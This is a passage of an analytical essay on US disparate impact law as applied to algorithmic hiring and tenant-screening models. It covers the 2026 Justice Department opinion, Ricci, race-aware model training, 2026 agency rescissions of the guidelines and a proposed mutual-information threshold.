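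A later hiring case, *Harper v. Sirius XM*, has less evidence to draw on. In the suit, filed in Michigan in August 2025, Arshon Harper alleges that the radio company used screening software from iCIMS to reject him for about 150 technology jobs. He says the software relied on proxies for race such as education, work history and postcode. Like Mobley, he began with his own rejections and had no selection rates. But he sued the employer instead of the vendor, so the defendant should at least have the relevant applicant records.

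### How often such claims succeed

Plaintiffs who survive an early motion may still lose. In a 2006 study of federal employment cases, Selmi found that plaintiffs with disparate impact claims succeeded in about a quarter of district court decisions and about a fifth of appeals. Stacy Seicshnaydre's 2013 study of housing cases found a similar rate in federal appeals courts, where plaintiffs received a favourable decision on 18 of 92 disparate impact claims.

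Neither count can predict how a case against an algorithm will end. Both cover written decisions and omit settled cases, in which the plaintiffs may have had stronger evidence. They also predate most lawsuits over machine-learning models. Plaintiffs who obtain a model's scores should have an advantage, because scores are easier to analyse than a manager's impressions. The *Mobley* discovery rulings show how difficult it can be to obtain them.

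None of the suits over Workday, SafeRent, State Farm and Sirius XM is known to have reached a judgment on the merits. A Connecticut case over CoreLogic's tenant-screening software did go to trial, and in 2023 a federal judge rejected the housing discrimination claims. The plaintiffs appealed. The software applied fixed rules, sorting criminal records into categories that landlords had chosen, so the case offers little guidance on how a judge would weigh a trained predictive model's impact ratio against evidence that the model is accurate.

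Settlements rarely make selection rates public. A company that settles usually denies liability and has no reason to publish them. Even if both sides' experts have calculated the rates, they may remain in confidential reports that nobody files in court. The SafeRent settlement specifies what the company may no longer do, but not how many Black or white voucher holders fell below landlords' minimum scores. Meta's settlement included numerical targets, an outside reviewer and public reports because the government insisted on them. A private class could ask for the same, though its members may reasonably prefer a larger payment or an immediate ban on the score.

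## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion that the guidelines push employers to balance by race

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers to make decisions based on race to avoid racial disparities. It also argued that federal enforcement had relied too heavily on disparities from the start.

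The Justice Department's opinion also claims that a measure changes behaviour. The studies of Pymetrics and Meta raised the concern that a company could meet a numerical standard without helping the people the standard was meant to protect. The Justice Department is concerned about applicants who lose out when an employer adjusts its selections by race to avoid legal risk.

### From a gap in results to likely intent

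In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional "as currently interpreted and applied", particularly in the EEOC's own rules and guidance. Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser answered on 9 June that they were not, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). He objected to the EEOC's reading of the provisions and proposed a narrower one that he thought would make them constitutional.

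Gaiser starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or press private employers to do so. He says that nearly every hiring practice leaves some group worse off than another. If an employer can be liable for a gap regardless of its motives, it has a reason to consider race in order to close the gap. He therefore calls the EEOC's approach "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate", presumably "qualified" because an employer can still keep a practice it can justify.

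Gaiser's solution is to treat a disparity as evidence of what the employer probably intended. Justice Scalia suggested in 2009 that disparate impact might survive as an "evidentiary tool" for finding hidden discrimination. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Gaiser would read Title VII in much the same way, which would make each step of a case harder for the plaintiff.

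| Step | Existing approach | Gaiser's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie case | The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a group. | She must also rule out other causes, and plead facts showing causation from the start. |
| Business necessity | The employer shows that the practice is related to this job. | The employer shows that it is rational, convenient or helpful. Tests and diploma requirements count as job-related unless shown otherwise. |
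| Less discriminatory alternative | The plaintiff identifies a practice that works about as well. | It must work equally well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. |

The second row is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down a diploma requirement and general intelligence tests. Gaiser answers that the case carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes intent plausible, but the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court still ruled for the employees, reasoning that Congress cared about the consequences of a practice as well as its motive.

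A standard based on likely intent would protect most learned models, because when a model picks up a proxy for race from its training data, there is usually no reason to suspect that anyone intended this. A vendor could easily call a model "helpful" if it picked out applicants who resembled current staff, as Pymetrics' models did. An employer with a choice like Upstart's could refuse the fairer model because its effectiveness was debatable.

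Gaiser left age discrimination out of his analysis because the Constitution restricts age classifications much less than racial ones. So the opinion doesn't cover the age claim against Workday.

### The four-fifths rule goes unmentioned

Gaiser, writing for the Office of Legal Counsel, never mentions the four-fifths rule. He cites sections 4B, 4C and 4E of the guidelines, but not section 4D, which contains it. He mainly objects to the validation requirements. He counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items that an employer must document, depending on how it validates a test. He expects employers to avoid this burden by balancing their selections by race.

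The omission weakens the argument. The guidelines don't require validation when a practice has no adverse impact. Gaiser replies in a footnote that "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact on some protected group". But under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally ignore small gaps. An employer that selects 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.84, so it would not normally have to validate anything. It could keep that eight-point gap indefinitely, even though its selections would be far from proportional.

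His argument is much stronger for employers just below the 0.80 line. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 390 of 1,000 Black applicants. Hiring ten more Black applicants would raise its ratio from 0.78 to 0.80. That could cost far less than a validation study, and the employer could choose those ten because of their race. Employers above the line feel some pressure too, because a ratio of 0.84 does not prevent a private suit in courts that accept statistical significance alone.

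### *Ricci*: when correcting a disparity is disparate treatment

Gaiser's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral promotion exams. On the captain's exam, Black and Hispanic candidates each passed at 0.59 times the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four.

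The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The ratio of 0.59 was enough for a prima facie case but fell far short of that standard. The city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and the Court found no strong evidence of either. So an employer that fails the four-fifths test can't use the ratio alone to justify discarding the results.

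Timing also mattered, because the candidates had spent months preparing for exams they expected to count. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Gaiser acknowledges that New Haven lost because it lacked strong evidence that it would be liable. He argues that this makes the problem worse, because the mere threat of a claim led the city to discriminate. He relies heavily on a separate opinion in which Scalia wrote that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". No other justice joined that opinion, and the majority left the constitutional question open.

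### Using race in training but not in prediction

Suppose a developer knows the race of the past applicants in her training data and uses it to compare models or to penalize models with large racial disparities. The finished model doesn't receive anyone's race, so two applicants with the same answers get the same score. Using race in the finished model would be much easier to challenge, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race. It is less clear whether using race only in training is disparate treatment.

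In 2020, legal scholar Jason Bent treated this as a question of affirmative action. As Swisher summarizes his view, some race-aware fairness constraints should survive constitutional and statutory challenges. Pauline Kim, who wrote the four-fifths paper with Manish Raghavan, disagreed with that starting point in 2022, arguing that the first question is whether a particular technique discriminates against anyone. If a model underrates Black applicants because the training data contain too few of them, a developer who collects more data about them has used race to correct an error. On Kim's account, the developer needs no special justification, because white applicants had no right to benefit from the error.

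Swisher similarly argues that a limit on how closely a model's output tracks race affects the design of the system and gives no individual a benefit or burden because of race. He concedes that a hostile court might disagree.

The Office of Legal Counsel doesn't discuss models, but Gaiser states a rule that would cover many of them. He writes that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination when it is "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On this view, the rule applies even if the finished model never receives race as an input. Anyone the original model would have selected but the constrained one doesn't could say they lost their place because the developer wanted a better ratio.

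The arguments fit some techniques better than others. In the earlier example, where groups A and B took the same test, the developer could use group data to find and remove questions unrelated to the job. Kim's argument is strong here because the people who then pass have passed a better test. If the developer instead sets the training software to reach a ratio of 0.80, and the model does so by rewarding a hobby common in group B, the result is hard to call a correction. If she waits until real applicants have their scores and then discards the results because she dislikes the ratio, her position is close to New Haven's.

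So training a model to reach a fixed ratio is one of the legally riskiest ways to use race in training, even though developers adopted the practice partly for legal protection. Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models is safer, but Gaiser's rule could apply to that too. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice.

Bent's route has also become harder since he wrote. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. On 29 June 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. DirectEmployers (2026) notes that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines to defend new actions. Two older Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* and *Johnson*, still allow some voluntary plans. Kim's argument does not depend on those decisions if the technique isn't discrimination.

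### The replies, and what employers do

On 1 July, former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarized in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not depend on motive. They also argued that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts, and that *Ricci* had already reconciled disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims. They were right about the wording, and *Ricci* did reconcile the two claims under the statute, but the majority expressly put off the constitutional question.

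The former officials also objected that Gaiser had offered no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions. He relies on *Ricci*, judges' predictions and legal scholarship, and cites no study of how often employers make such decisions. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), a joint reply with other civil rights groups, warns that his changes would make it easier to exclude capable workers. The Center also credits disparate impact liability with making employers more rigorous about their selection criteria, which is also a claim about behaviour that needs evidence.

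Some evidence supports Gaiser's view. New Haven discarded its exam results, Connecticut apparently set its pass mark in *Teal* with the racial gap in mind, and Pymetrics refused to release models that failed the ratio.

Pymetrics' models left large gaps at dozens of positions, though such gaps should be rare if the pressure to balance by race were as strong as Gaiser suggests. This is not a clean test, because some of these employers were outside the United States and any of them could have balanced their final hires later. But Kline and colleagues' experiment also found discrimination against distinctively Black names at some large American companies, which a general habit of balancing in favour of Black applicants would not produce.

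The civil rights groups' claim is also open to doubt. An employer can skip validation by eliminating the gap, so the guidelines can encourage careful counting without encouraging better tests. That option also creates the pressure to balance by race that worries Gaiser. Employers would gain less from adjusting the ratio if they had to show that their tests were job-related whatever the ratio was. Gaiser would instead make job-relatedness so easy to show that employers would rarely need to adjust the ratio. That would reduce the pressure to balance, but it would also protect tests that hardly work.

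Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the Justice Department's announcement that businesses could now "hire based on performance". But in August, several advisers to employers told SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, that employers should keep testing for adverse impact and validating their tools. One consultant feared that the change would encourage employers to use AI tools "without guardrails". It is too early for good data on what employers have done since June.

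### The law in December 2026

The opinion is part of a wider policy. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims before the opinion appeared, and on 4 June 2026 it adopted a plan that prioritized enforcement against intentional discrimination.

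The EEOC, the main federal sponsor of the 1978 guidelines, is close to rescinding their interpretive parts. Its regulatory agenda listed the rescission as a final rule, with action projected for November 2026 and effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC then sent the rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have published a final rule as of early December, so its version of the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, is still in the federal code.

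According to Seyfarth, another law firm, the record-keeping parts are being handled separately and had only reached the proposal stage. This is probably because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The rest of the guidelines are the agency's interpretation of the law, so it can withdraw them more easily.

Other agencies acted before the Justice Department. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the guidelines in an interim rule that took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring tests be job-related, professionally developed and based on an analysis of the job. On paper, then, agencies must justify a test even if it shows no disparity. The new rule does not specify how much evidence they need.

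In August, the Labor Department issued a rule rescinding its race and sex discrimination regulations for federal contractors, because the president had revoked the order behind them (Federal Register, 2026). HR Daily Advisor reported that this removed the department's only regulations containing the guidelines, effective 26 October. In December 2025, the Justice Department had dropped disparate impact from its own rules on federally funded programmes. Swisher notes that the housing department proposed in January 2026 to eliminate its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. The lending regulator removed the effects test in July.

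The EEOC has also begun to give up data and guidance that support these claims. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end employers' yearly workforce reports, the kind that a judge ordered Workday to produce. Without these reports, it would be harder to tell whether employers change whom they hire once the guidelines are gone. In October, the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026).

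The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts or repeal the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII. She would have to do it without the EEOC's help, and the employer could ask the judge to adopt Gaiser's reading. Employers with race-aware models also risk claims from white applicants, who can cite the same opinion to argue disparate treatment.

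State law matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. SHRM reports that New Jersey recently expanded disparate impact liability, Illinois wrote it into statute, and California and Colorado also recognise it. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. According to Littler, Colorado will start requiring employers to send the state their workforce data in July 2027, even if the federal reports end. Connecticut's employment law also allows disparate impact claims, but the state's courts generally follow federal precedent, so a Supreme Court ruling in favour of Gaiser's view could weaken those claims.

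### Could a developer game mutual information too?

If the four-fifths rule disappears, lawmakers could replace it with a different threshold. Swisher proposes one based on the mutual information between a model's decision $Y$ and a protected trait $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The result is zero if the decision reveals nothing about the trait. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, it is one bit if the decision reveals the trait completely. In his example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits. As an illustration, he suggests that a model above 0.1 bits could be presumed discriminatory. This approach has an advantage for plaintiffs, who now have to look for a specific practice, because they would not have to work out which of a model's hundreds of inputs caused the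 problem.

The illustrative ceiling is far looser than the four-fifths rule. The table assumes equal numbers of white and Black applicants.

| White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | Mutual information | Above 0.1 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.278 | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.007 | No |
| 50% | 16% | 0.32 | 0.098 | No |
| 2% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.010 | No |

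The last row is the most troubling for hiring software. An employer that interviews 2% of white applicants and no Black applicants would reach only a tenth of the ceiling. When an employer rejects nearly everyone, most decisions reveal almost nothing about race, so the average across all applicants stays low.

Small groups cause a similar problem. If Black applicants make up 10% of the pool and the model selects half of the white applicants and none of the Black ones, the result is 0.093 bits, which also passes. Swisher offers a version that divides the result by the entropy of the protected trait, a measure of how uncertain a random applicant's race is. With a limit of 10%, this model would fail, but one that selected 50% of white applicants and 11% of Black applicants would still pass.

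Lawmakers could set a lower ceiling, but a developer could tune a model to meet it, just as she can with a ratio of 0.80. The best permitted model would again tend to be right at the limit. She could also still choose a favourable cutoff or test sample.

Besides setting a ceiling, Swisher would have developers give an agency their training data, inputs and test results before using a model for important decisions, which would make it harder to choose flattering data. But only developers above the ceiling would have to show a compelling reason and prove that no less discriminatory design would work, so those below it would not have to look for a better model. The ceiling would also invite Gaiser's objection, because developers would have to weaken the link between selection and race even when a legitimate qualification explained it.
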